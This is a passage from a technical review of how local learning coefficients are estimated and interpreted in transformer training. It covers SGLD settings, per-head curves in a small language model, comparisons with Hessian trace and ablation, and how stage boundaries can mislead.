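The factor *nβ* follows from the volume formula. If the volume with loss up to *K* above the minimum is proportional to *K*^λ, the amount of space at exactly *K* is proportional to *K*^(λ−1). Sampling weights that space by e^(−*nβK*), so the average of *K* is λ/*nβ*, and multiplying by *nβ* recovers λ. For example, with *nβ* at 30, an average rise of 0.5 in the loss gives an estimate of 15 for λ.

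The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with noise added. Starting from a copy of the checkpoint, the program repeats the update

*w* ← *w* − (η/2)[*nβ* ∇ℓ(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √η × random noise,

where η is the step size and the program computes the gradient ∇ℓ on a random batch. The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling. Each step supplies one draw, and a series of steps is called a chain.

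### Restricting the measurement to a component

To measure one component, Wang and colleagues divide the weights into the component's own, *V*, and all the others, *U*. They freeze *U* at its values in the checkpoint and run SGLD on *V* alone. The component's weight-refined coefficient is the average rise in loss multiplied by *nβ*.

For an attention head, *V* contains the matrices that compute its attention scores and those that determine what it copies and writes. For a layer, *V* contains all the layer's weights. For a pair of heads, *V* contains the weights of both, which vary together during sampling. Wang and colleagues measured the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 this way, separately and as a pair.

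One can also restrict the data instead of the weights. If the program computes the loss on computer code instead of general text, both while sampling and while averaging, the result is a data-refined coefficient. One can also apply both restrictions at once.

| Version | Weights that move | Data for the loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | All | Training data | How precisely must the whole network's weights be set? |
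| Weight-refined | One component's | Training data | How precisely must this component's weights be set, given the rest? |
| Data-refined | All | A chosen kind | How much of that precision matters for this kind of data? |
| Both | One component's | A chosen kind | How much does this component hold about this kind of data? |

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient on data in which the predictions of a one-layer transformer replaced the actual next tokens. The coefficient then reflects only patterns that a one-layer model can learn, so it can show when a head in the larger model begins to learn more complicated ones.

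Because the other weights are frozen, a head's coefficient depends on what the rest of the network does with its output. If a later head begins to rely on that output during a stage, moving the first head's weights will raise the loss more, even if training has not changed them.

Ji and colleagues measured how much weights elsewhere in Pythia-1B affect a component's Fisher trace, which adds up how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in that component's weights. The estimated coefficient is proportional to this trace as long as the draws stay very close to the checkpoint. They built hybrid networks with some weights from each of two checkpoints to find which weights caused each component's trace to change. Over 33 components, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the remaining weights, mostly in later layers, for 44%.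 A turn in one head's curve is therefore a sign that something relevant to the head changed, but that change may have been elsewhere in the network.

Freezing can also hide a role that two components share. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output *a* + *b* − *ab*, where both *a* and *b* are 1. If either variable is held at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of the other, so each variable's separate coefficient is 0. When both can vary, the joint coefficient is 1/2. For heads that may substitute for each other, such as the two previous-token heads, measuring the pair can reveal a shared role that measuring each head separately misses.

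The choice of components also determines how much of a network goes unmeasured. If each head in the small model uses 32 of the 256 numbers at a position, as is usual with eight heads, it has about 33,000 weights. The 16 heads together then hold about half a million of the model's 3 million weights. A study of the heads alone leaves out the other weights, most of which convert tokens into lists of numbers and the final lists into predictions.

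### The settings and what they do

For each measurement, Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, *nβ* of 30 and localization of 200. They ran four chains of 200 draws and kept every draw. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which studies small transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships, uses a localization 20,000 times weaker.

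| Measurement | Step size | *nβ* | Localization γ | Chains | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: small language model | 0.001 | 30 | 200 | 4 | 200, all kept |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure*: regression models | 0.00005 | 30 | 0.01 | 8 | 4,000, first 2,500 discarded |
| Ji and colleagues: one head of Pythia-1B | 0.000025 | 1.77 | 0.012 | 2 | 160, all averaged |
| Ji and colleagues: all of Pythia-1B | 0.000005 | 1.77 | 0.1 | 2 | 210, all averaged |

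These numbers affect what the estimate counts. If the loss is quadratic and the chains run long enough, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × *nβ*μ/(*nβ*μ + γ)

to the estimate, a formula that Ji and colleagues derive. A very steep direction contributes the full 1/2. With *nβ* at 30 and γ at 200, a direction with a curvature of about 6.7 contributes half of that, and much shallower ones contribute almost nothing. This helps to explain why the estimated LLC of the small language model rises by only about 58 over the whole of training, although a network with 3 million weights could in principle have an LLC of 1.5 million.

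Theory recommends a value of β that depends on the number of samples, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers prefer other values because SGLD behaves better with them. They try many combinations of settings and look for a range where the estimates are stable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which needs the same kind of sampling, varied step size, *nβ* and localization across several checkpoints. Using several checkpoints is sensible because settings that work late in training may fail early on.

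Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely a change can be dated. Most of Pythia-1B's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so two components that change 500 steps apart may appear to change together. Closer spacing takes more computation. In the small model, measuring all 16 heads at every hundredth step would take 6.4 million SGLD steps (500 checkpoints × 16 heads × 800 steps per measurement), which is 128 times the number of steps in the training run.

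### A boundary that moved

Wang and colleagues also computed the LLC of the whole small model on many kinds of data, including stories, scientific abstracts, several human languages and code. The curves mostly showed the same stages, but LM3 changed. On some datasets, the fall in the LLC that defines LM3 flattened out. On the others, the fall ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500.

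They think the settings are a likelier cause than the data, because they had raised *nβ* from 23 to 30 since the original study. The original curve also used text from the Pile, and the Pile is among the datasets with the earlier dates, which supports their explanation. But *nβ* was 30 for all the datasets, so it cannot explain why the curve flattened on some and shifted on others, and the kind of data must matter too.

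The formula for a quadratic loss shows how changing *nβ* could move a boundary. If localization stays at 200, raising *nβ* from 23 to 30 increases the contribution of the shallowest directions by about 30%, but increases that of a direction with a curvature of 100 by only 2%. If shallow and steep directions change at different times in training, this reweighting shifts the point at which their total levels off.

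The start of LM3 moved by 1,000 steps, half the original length of the stage. A claim that a head peaks 500 steps before a stage boundary therefore means little if the head and the boundary were measured with different settings. Comparing two heads under the same settings is safer, but a change in *nβ* could still shift one head's peak more than the other's if one has more of its curvature in shallow directions. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement at several values of *nβ* and reporting how far each peak moves. A gap between two heads is convincing only if it is larger than those shifts.

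### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC assumes the checkpoint is a local minimum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check this and that it is unlikely to be true in the middle of training. Data-refined coefficients are further from meeting the condition, since nobody trained the model to minimize its loss on code alone.

When a checkpoint lies on a slope, SGLD can move downhill and find weights with lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that the estimate on a perfectly straight slope with gradient *g* is −(*nβ*)²‖*g*‖²/γ, or −4.5‖*g*‖² with the settings of Wang and colleagues. The estimate for a head that is still learning quickly may therefore be too low just when a researcher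 wants to date the head's change.

Stronger localization reduces this error, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training once localization is strong enough. But it also makes shallow directions contribute less to the estimate.

Cai proposes using the variance of the loss across the draws instead of its average. At an ideal minimum, *nβ* times the rise in loss has an average and a variance that both equal λ, and the variance can be computed without knowing the loss at the minimum. The variance includes extra noise because each draw's loss comes from a random batch. Cai estimates that noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches and subtracts it.

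In five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, the correction removed 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training. It also revealed a dip and then a rise that were not visible in the uncorrected curves. However, a slope still affects the corrected variance, which in Cai's straight-slope example is the same size as the error in the average but positive. The method solves the problem of the unknown minimum, but it does not make an unfinished checkpoint equivalent to a finished one.

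### Trusting the order more than the size

Mathematicians can calculate the true LLC only for a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) presents a new formula for an upper bound in three-layer networks, where an earlier bound was in some cases far from the known value. No one knows the true values for transformers. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the size of their estimates but have reason to believe the order, so a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true LLC too.

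Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested this idea on deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by a series of matrices and whose true LLCs can be calculated. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. Plain SGLD could produce accurate averages at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its chains broke down at those same sizes. A version with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ordered pairs of networks by LLC more reliably.

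The same study measured individual heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer. Hitchcock and Hoogland had no true values to compare against, so they looked at consistency. Only the preconditioned sampler, not plain SGLD, produced consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed outright, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

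This is a concern for the small language model, because Wang and colleagues used plain SGLD. Three further training runs gave similar curves for similar heads, which is reassuring, but a consistent bias could recur in every run. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD was accurate at ordinary solutions but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones, where the most changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. This bias could put two heads in the wrong order if they differ a lot in degeneracy.

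Some later work has adopted preconditioning, including the physics study and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

### Components of a billion-parameter model

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports LLC estimates for whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress, as expected if the LLC measures information in the weights. This supports the estimates for whole models at that scale but is not evidence about estimates for single heads.

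Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on every component and layer of Pythia-1B, and on the full model, at all 154 public checkpoints. They set the step size and localization separately for heads, MLPs, layers and the full model, which makes it hard to compare the size of a head's estimate with that of its layer.

Their results suggest that the ranking of the components is reliable. Averaging over only the last 60 steps of each chain, instead of all 160, nearly doubled a typical estimate but barely changed the ranking, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions.

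The draws were also not local, which is a more serious problem. They moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues made localization strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the pull toward the checkpoint, not the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the ordinary estimates as responses to large disturbances. Wang and colleagues used much stronger localization, but a weight that has no effect on the loss would still drift by about 0.07 in their chains. Whether that drift counts as local depends on how large the small model's weights are.

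Ji and colleagues instead restricted the draws to a region where the model's predictions hardly change. The loss there is almost exactly quadratic, so they could calculate each direction's contribution from its curvature without running chains. This measurement is better controlled, but it doesn't give a single true number, because the curvatures range smoothly from steep to nearly flat, with no gap separating directions that matter from those that don't. Over the range where they relied on the measurement, each tenfold increase in the equivalent of *nβ* multiplied the count of directions that matter by about four. Any coefficient for a component of Pythia-1B therefore depends on the chosen scale, and coefficients for different components or checkpoints are comparable only at the same scale.

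### Comparison with curvature and ablation

A simpler measure of the loss around a checkpoint is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The trace adds up the curvature along every weight, whereas the LLC is closer to a count of constrained directions. Replacing a loss of *w*² with 100*w*² multiplies the trace by 100 but leaves the LLC at 1/2. For a loss of *w*⁴, the trace at the minimum is 0 even though changing the weight still raises the loss, and the LLC is 1/4.

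Wang and colleagues estimated the trace by multiplying the Hessian by 50 random vectors, a method that needs little tuning. For the whole small model, the trace shows the change from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4, but not the change from LM2 to LM3. After LM4 it keeps rising, while the LLC mostly levels off. The trace depends on curvature at a single point and the LLC estimate on gradients at many points nearby, so the two are unlikely to share the same error, and boundaries that appear in both deserve more confidence. The missing change in the trace is another reason for caution about the start of LM3, the boundary that moved by 1,000 steps.

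They also compared the rLLC with the rise in loss after three kinds of ablation: replacing a head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts (mean ablation), or with its output on another text (resampling ablation). The measures differ in which heads they separate.

| Head | rLLC | Hessian trace | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4, previous-token | Distinct | Long plateau in mid-training | Scores rise in LM4 |
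| 0:5, which attends to the current token | Distinct | Distinct by size | Visible, most clearly with resampling |
| 0:0, which attends to spaces early on | Shaped like the other multigram heads, but higher | Not singled out | Distinct until LM5 |
| 1:6, induction | Distinct | Resembles the multigram heads | Less distinct |
| 1:7, induction | Distinct | Later peak than other heads | Clear rise in LM4 |

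A researcher using only the Hessian trace could mistake head 1:6 for a multigram head, which mainly predicts memorized sequences, and one using only the rLLC could overlook the unusual early role of head 0:0. The results also depend on the type of ablation. Head 1:3 has a peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 with zero ablation, but not with the other two types. At the end of training, the heads rank in nearly the same order by resampling ablation as by the rLLC.

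Ablation and the LLC can also disagree for a reason other than noise. Ji and colleagues give the example of a single weight θ with a loss of ½*s*²(θ − 1)². Its LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero *s*, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by *s*²/2, which can be very small or very large. A component can thus become much more important, as measured by ablation, without any change in its true LLC if training only strengthens what it already does.

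In Pythia-1B, agreement between the two measures depended heavily on the text. The estimated coefficients and zero ablation ranked the 144 components similarly on artificial strings of nested brackets, where the model had to supply the right closing bracket, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. A researcher who wants to know when a component becomes important to the model's predictions should therefore ablate it at successive checkpoints as well as estimate its coefficient.

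## What the head-by-head curves show in a small language model

Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient of each of the small language model's 16 attention heads throughout training. The curves start out much alike, then separate into groups that rise, peak and fall at different times. This is evidence against each stage being a single reorganization, which should make most of the curves turn at about the same points. But some groups come to depend on one another, so the changes don't look entirely independent either.

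### What each head does

To interpret the curves, Wang and colleagues needed evidence, separate from the coefficients, of what each head does. They mean-ablated each head and searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. A program checked whether each of these tokens continued a repeated sequence, closed a bracket, or completed a memorized sequence. They labeled each head by the pattern that explained the most tokens.

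Some labels are much better supported than others. Closing brackets and quotation marks accounted for 98% of the tokens for head 1:5. Similar patterns accounted for only 23% for head 0:7, and the researchers had to read examples to confirm what that head does.

| Type | Heads | Work at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the preceding token, especially in proper nouns (0:1) and dates (0:4) |
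| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token, for reasons that are unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram, first layer | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Predict memorized sequences; 0:7 also helps to match brackets |
| Multigram, second layer | 1:0 to 1:5 | Predict memorized sequences; 1:5 closes brackets, and 1:3 completes pairs such as "neither ... nor" |

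Heads of the same type have coefficient curves with similar heights, shapes, and turning points. In the second layer, multigram heads that memorize more sequences tend to have higher coefficients, while the induction and bracket-matching heads have lower ones. This makes sense if the coefficient measures information, because an induction head applies one rule to any repeated sequence, while a multigram head has to store each sequence it predicts.

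Theoretical work on simplified transformers has found a similar progression, in which heads start out alike and later differ. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, derive an initial phase in which heads do not specialize, after which they specialize in several steps. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a competitive phase, in which all the heads attend to the most important positions, and then a cooperative phase, in which they learn different patterns. In its mathematical model, nearly identical heads influence each other from the start, and when one starts to learn something new, the rest adjust to compensate.

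If real heads behave like this, even their separation is partly a joint process. The small language model's early curves are consistent with that idea but cannot confirm it, because two heads can hold the same amount of information about different things.

### Grouping the curves

Wang and colleagues also tested whether clustering algorithms could recover the types from the curves alone. They joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on computer code from GitHub, then used four algorithms to sort the heads within each layer into a chosen number of groups.

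The algorithms measure similarity between curves differently. Ordinary K-means and hierarchical clustering compare curves checkpoint by checkpoint. K-means with dynamic time warping can stretch or compress one curve in time to fit another, and a shape-based version of K-means ignores differences in height.

All four gave very consistent results in the second layer. With two groups, the induction heads separated from the six multigram heads. With four, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair was 1:3 and 1:5, which both complete things that an earlier token opened. The split between the other two pairs didn't match any obvious difference in what the heads do. With more than four groups, the two induction heads fell into separate groups.

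The heads in the first layer grouped less cleanly. With two groups, the previous-token heads and the current-token head were in the same group as 0:0, a multigram head. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head separated from that group, depending on the algorithm.

Wang and colleagues chose three or four groups in the first layer and two or four in the second by looking at the curves. They tried three standard scores for clustering quality, but these didn't help, probably because each layer has only eight curves. Choosing by eye makes the match between groups and types weaker evidence, since someone who knows the types can pick the number of groups that fits them. Agreement among the algorithms adds little support because they all used the same curves, so an error in the estimates would affect them all.

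The evidence from the second layer is still fairly convincing. Two groups is the simplest choice, and there are 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight, so a random pair would be the induction heads less than 4% of the time.

However, heads of one type may develop alike because they learn from the same patterns in the data, so similar curves do not show that heads influence each other. Wang and colleagues call the structure of the data a leading explanation for specialization. They cite *Semantic Cognition* (2004), in which Rogers and McClelland argue that networks learn distinctions in "waves of differentiation" and that the timing depends on which properties vary together in the training data.

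The procedure also could not have discovered a circuit, because each algorithm grouped only heads from the same layer. A previous-token head and an induction head work together, but they are in different layers.

### Two induction heads at different times

The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 are in the same layer and end training with almost the same coefficient on general text, but they form several thousand steps apart.

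The difference is clearest on code, which repeats variable names and bits of syntax. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients on code than on general text, and that multigram heads specializing in sequences uncommon in code would have lower ones. Both predictions held, and head 1:6 stood out the most. Ablation supported this. The tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 often involved punctuation and special characters, while those that depended on 1:7 came more from ordinary language.

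On code, the curve for head 1:7 bends and peaks several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6. LM4 lasts only 8,500 steps, so this gap is a large part of the stage.

Wang and colleagues checked the order by ablating one head at a time at successive checkpoints. Their score for in-context learning, the loss late in a text minus the loss early in it, drops as the model improves. With head 1:6 ablated, the model has to rely on 1:7, and the score drops around when 1:7 peaks. With 1:7 ablated, the score drops later, around when 1:6 peaks.

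This is good evidence that the heads form separately. Ablation and the coefficient work in different ways, and the gap is several times the 1,000 steps by which a boundary of LM3 moved between studies. The Hessian trace fits this less well, since by that measure head 1:7 peaks late. But the trace for head 1:6 has two peaks, and the researchers could not tell whether the second was real, so the trace does not show a clear order.

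They then measured the two heads as a single component. The joint curve on code has one turning point, which coincides with the end of the whole model's improvement at in-context learning. Whether the induction heads seem to form in one event or two therefore depends on the choice of component. The joint curve reasonably describes the job the heads share, which is finished only once, but its single turning point doesn't mean that both heads formed then.

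It is unclear why head 1:6 develops later. Head 1:7 may first learn to continue the common repetitions in ordinary text, which would shift the remaining gains for 1:6 toward code. The delay would then result from coupling between the heads. Or the patterns that 1:6 specializes in may take longer to learn, whatever 1:7 does. Both explanations predict the observed order, so distinguishing them would require holding back 1:7 during training.

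### Heads that change jobs

The labels describe heads at the end of training. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis at step 8,500, the end of LM3, and found several heads doing something else.

| Head | Step 8,500 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Attends to earlier spaces; predicts "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago" | Ordinary multigram head; predicts "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago" |
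| 1:0 | No apparent part in predicting "ago" | Predicts "ago" after periods of time |
| 0:7 | Predicts parts of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions"; helps to complete "than" after "more" | Helps to match brackets; 1:1 now completes "than" |
| 0:1, 0:4 | Predict simple memorized sequences | Previous-token heads |

A head's curve therefore follows one set of weights, whose function can change during training. A turning point in the curve for head 0:7 might mean that the head is losing one function, gaining another, or both.

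Hoogland and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads help predict common sequences before any induction head exists. The analysis at step 8,500 supports this, since heads 0:1 and 0:4 were already predicting such sequences when the induction heads were only starting to form. This is consistent with the induction circuit forming through a chain of changes, but it does not show that the previous-token heads would have finished developing without the induction heads.

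The "ago" sequence moves from head 0:0 to head 1:0, and the changes in the two heads are probably connected. Once 1:0 predicts "ago" well, 0:0 can stop predicting it with little increase in the loss, and its weights can then change in other ways. But the comparison covers only two checkpoints, 41,500 steps apart, so it cannot show whether 1:0 learned the sequence before or after 0:0 lost it.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns, reports similar shifts between heads during training. Some heads mattered early and then lost influence, while others, sometimes in the same layer, began to encode the relevant information. The paper calls this "passing the baton" and describes the finding as preliminary.

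### The multigram circuit

The best evidence that changes in different layers belong together comes from the multigram heads. A single head can predict many simple sequences, but more complicated ones may need heads in both layers. Until about LM3, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model, so Wang and colleagues expected any joint prediction across layers to start around then. They also expected this to displace some of the simple sequences the heads had already learned.

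To test this, they measured each head's coefficient on the predictions of a one-layer transformer. These curves resemble the ordinary ones early in training and begin to differ around LM3. During LM3, the curves for the first-layer multigram heads start to fall while those for the second-layer heads rise. The curves for the second-layer multigram heads don't start to fall until LM5, and they fall much less.

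The first-layer heads apparently lose information about simple sequences. This is easy to explain for previous-token and induction heads, which take on other functions. It is more surprising for first-layer multigram heads, because ablation shows that they predict memorized sequences throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were switching to a supporting role, mainly passing information to second-layer multigram heads.

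### Testing the connection with nested brackets

Head 0:7 suggested where to look because, by the end of training, ablating it damages many of the same predictions as ablating 1:5, the second-layer head that closes brackets. Closing a bracket is harder when one pair sits inside another, because the model must work out which pair to close first. In a quotation inside parentheses, for example, the quotation mark has to close before the parenthesis.

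Wang and colleagues tested whether 1:5 uses the first-layer multigram heads for this. Their method, path patching, has two main steps:

1. Run the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, and record the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model again with those heads intact, but replace the output of 1:5 with the recorded one.

In the second run, the first-layer heads can still perform all their other functions, so any rise in the loss must be because 1:5 lacks information it normally gets from them.

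The replacement raised the loss on artificial sentences with nested brackets, and head 1:5's dependence on the first-layer heads appeared at about the time the researchers had predicted from the other measurements. Without nesting, the same replacement did some damage during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. Head 1:5 therefore seems to end up depending on the first-layer heads mainly for nested brackets. Wang and colleagues believe this is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

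The test covers only one second-layer head, and it ablates all the first-layer multigram heads together, so it does not show how much head 0:7 contributes. Like any ablation, it cannot show whether the first-layer heads stopped handling simple sequences because the second-layer heads began to use their output.

### Composition scores that rise together

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the multigram heads in the two layers are connected. They used the K-composition score, which for an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 is

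‖*W*(2) *W*(1)‖ / (‖*W*(2)‖ × ‖*W*(1)‖).

Here *W*(1) is the matrix that turns what the earlier head attends to into its output, and *W*(2) is the matrix the later head uses to compute its attention scores. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes.

The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2 and begin to rise again in LM4. All five first-layer heads show this reversal, and each head's scores with the six second-layer multigram heads move closely together. Meanwhile, the scores between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads begin to fall. Wang and colleagues call the resulting pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit.

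Only the change in these scores over time suggests a connection, because their size is about what chance would produce. In a model with 256 numbers at each position, two heads with randomly oriented weights would score about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the multigram heads' scores range from roughly 0.02 to 0.08.

Some of the joint movement also comes from how the score is calculated. All six scores for a first-layer head include that head's matrix *W*(1), so a change in that head could move all six. But there are 30 pairs of multigram heads across the two layers, and no head belongs to more than six of them, so at least five heads must have changed at about the same time to turn all 30 scores. That is more coordination than one would expect from separate changes, although a shared influence from the data could also produce it.

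The current-token head 0:5 develops differently. Its composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises steeply toward the end of LM4 and falls just as steeply early in LM5. Wang and colleagues do not know what this rise and fall does for the model, but it shows that connections between heads are still changing in LM5, the long last stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

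### LM3 in other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same model three more times from different random starts. Every run produced the same types of head, though in different positions and numbers.

| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Second | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Third | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Fourth | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

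The new runs partly address the worry about choosing clusters by eye, because the main groups do not seem to be a product of one set of curves. The researchers used groups of curves from the original run to classify heads in the new runs, and mostly got the types right. However, the procedure mistook a previous-token head for a current-token head in one run, and failed to separate the current-token head from the rest in another.

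In each run, the number of previous-token heads equals the number of induction heads. This might mean that the two kinds are coupled, with a second head of one kind making a second head of the other more useful. The evidence is weak, though, because if two of the four runs gained a second previous-token head and two independently gained a second induction head, they would be the same two runs one time in six.

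The larger difference is in LM3. Wang and colleagues found that the whole-network LLC does not fall in some runs, so those runs have no LM3. But the coefficients of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2 in every run.

In the original run, the LLC rose by 48.9 over the first two stages and then fell by only 1.57 in LM3. Slightly faster growth elsewhere in the network would have cancelled that fall. The multigram heads can therefore go through the same change in two runs while the whole-network curve shows a separate stage in only one of them.

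This seems to conflict with Hoogland and colleagues, who found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs. But for the two-layer model, they set the localization strength to 100 rather than 200, and they used 20 chains for the main run instead of four. A fall of 1.57 could plausibly appear under only one of these sets of choices. The random starts may also have mattered.

LM3 is therefore better understood as the net result of several changes than as a single reorganization. Hoogland and colleagues associate LM3 with the formation of previous-token heads, but the fall in complexity that defines the stage probably comes at least partly from multigram heads, which are different heads with a different function. The previous-token scores also keep rising through LM4, so the change associated with LM3 continues after the stage ends.

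The turn in the multigram heads is the better-supported finding, but "after LM2" does not identify an exact point in training. If the LLC never falls, LM2 ends where the LLC's rise slows before picking up again, and whether that slowdown counts as a boundary depends on the chosen tolerance.

Wang and colleagues compare such falls to the pruning of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a child's brain. The brain grows too many synapses and later removes some of them, and both steps happen faster in the primary sensory areas than in the prefrontal cortex. Pruning is thus one kind of process that runs on different timetables in different parts of the brain. The same may be true of the heads, many of which gain information quickly and later lose some of it.

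### Several timetables with some links between them

LM4 is not one event if judged by synchrony, because its two induction heads form thousands of steps apart. The multigram heads' curves turn together after LM2 in all four runs, and the curves for their connections across layers turn together in LM4. Synchrony therefore seems stronger among multigram heads than across the stage as a whole, though this was judged by eye, without a comparison with chance.

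The evidence best supports shared form, but among heads of the same type rather than heads that change in the same stage. The induction heads have similar curves and do similar work even though they form at different times. Multigram heads resemble each other through every stage of training. A head's type is a good guide to how it develops, but two heads changing in LM4 is only weak evidence that they are related.

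Some of the changes are probably coupled. The induction heads use the previous-token heads, and head 1:5 comes to use first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets. The two circuits may also affect each other, since the first-layer multigram heads become less connected to the induction heads as they become more connected to the second-layer multigram heads. The network would then be a set of partly linked groups, somewhat like the broad areas in Case's account of children.

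These links cross the stage boundaries. The induction circuit starts to connect in LM2 and is complete only in LM4. The first-layer multigram heads begin to lose simple sequences in LM3, and the second-layer ones begin to lose some in LM5. If coupling is what makes a set of changes one reorganization, the changes in each circuit fit that description better than the changes in any of the five stages.

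## Comparing the whole-network curve with its parts

In the small language model, the curves for individual heads change direction at many different times, yet the curve for the whole network divides into five stages. This is not surprising if the whole-network curve is roughly the sum of the curves for its parts, because a sum can make several changes look like one and can level off when none of the component curves does.

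### Two changes that look like one

Suppose two components each go through an S-shaped change of the same size, following the logistic curve

1/(1 + e^(−(*t* − *c*)/*s*)).

Here *t* is the training step, *c* is the step at which the change is half complete, and *s* determines how gradual the change is. If *s* is 1,000 steps, the change takes about 4,400 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete. Its rate rises to a peak at *c* and then falls.

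The combined rate of the two curves has either one peak or two. By symmetry, it is level halfway between the two centres. This midpoint is a dip if both components' rate curves bend upward there, and a peak if both bend downward. Each rate curve changes from bending downward to bending upward at a distance of *s* ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32*s*, from its centre, so two peaks appear only if the centres are more than about 2.63*s* apart.

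With *s* at 1,000, two changes look like one event when they are 2,500 steps apart and like two when they are 4,000 steps apart. Even at 4,000 steps, the rate drops by only about a fifth between the peaks, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve. Unequal changes merge more easily. If one change is a quarter the size of the other, the smaller one has no peak of its own until they are about 4,600 steps apart.

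Hoogland and colleagues looked for stage boundaries where the slope is close to zero, and changes have to be even further apart to produce one. In the example with equal changes, the rate between them falls below a tenth of its peak only when they are about 8,700 steps apart, which is longer than the whole of LM4 (8,500 steps). Smoothing the curve also makes changes more likely to merge, because each one looks more gradual.

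Merging may explain why Wang and colleagues found only one turning point in the joint curve for induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, even though the heads form several thousand steps apart. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the joint curve is not simply the sum of the two separate curves.

### A plateau without a pause

The slope of a sum is the sum of its components' slopes, so a slope of zero can mean either that every component has stopped changing or that some are rising as fast as others are falling.

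Suppose most of a network gains two units of complexity every 1,000 steps, and one group of heads loses two units between steps 6,000 and 7,000. The total is flat between those steps, so a program that looks for plateaus will place a boundary there, even though the group is changing fastest then. A slightly larger loss would make the total fall, as it does in LM3, and a slightly smaller one would only slow its rise, as may happen in the training runs that have no LM3.

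The small language model undergoes opposing changes like these during LM3, when the coefficients for simple sequences fall in the first-layer multigram heads and rise in the second-layer ones.

Wang and colleagues describe the turning points of the whole-network curve, which mark the boundaries between stages, as places where some structure or behaviour finishes developing. That is reasonable if the components pause together. But the curve looks the same if the components keep changing and their changes cancel out. The boundary then falls in the middle of a change, and the network isn't staying near one solution, although the analogy with singular learning theory suggests that it is.

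### Sharp changes beneath a smooth loss

The loss is also an average over many predictions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements happen throughout training and that this averaging hides most of them. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), tracks the loss on each predicted token separately and divides it among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as raising one weight while lowering another.

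The method has three steps:

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals in training, the program finds the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions it has already chosen.
2. Divide up the changes in loss. Between one checkpoint and the next, the program credits direction *b* with a change of about (*b* · ∇ℓ) × (*b* · Δ*w*) in a token's loss. This is the slope of the loss along *b* times the distance the weights moved along *b*. The program also adds a correction for curvature.
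3. Group the tokens. Summing these changes over training gives every token one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves, taking one direction at a time, so a token that needs several skills can belong to several groups.

Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss ends up higher, because these probably reflect oscillation rather than learning. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose own loss rises along it. In their first experiment, this removed nearly half of the tokens.

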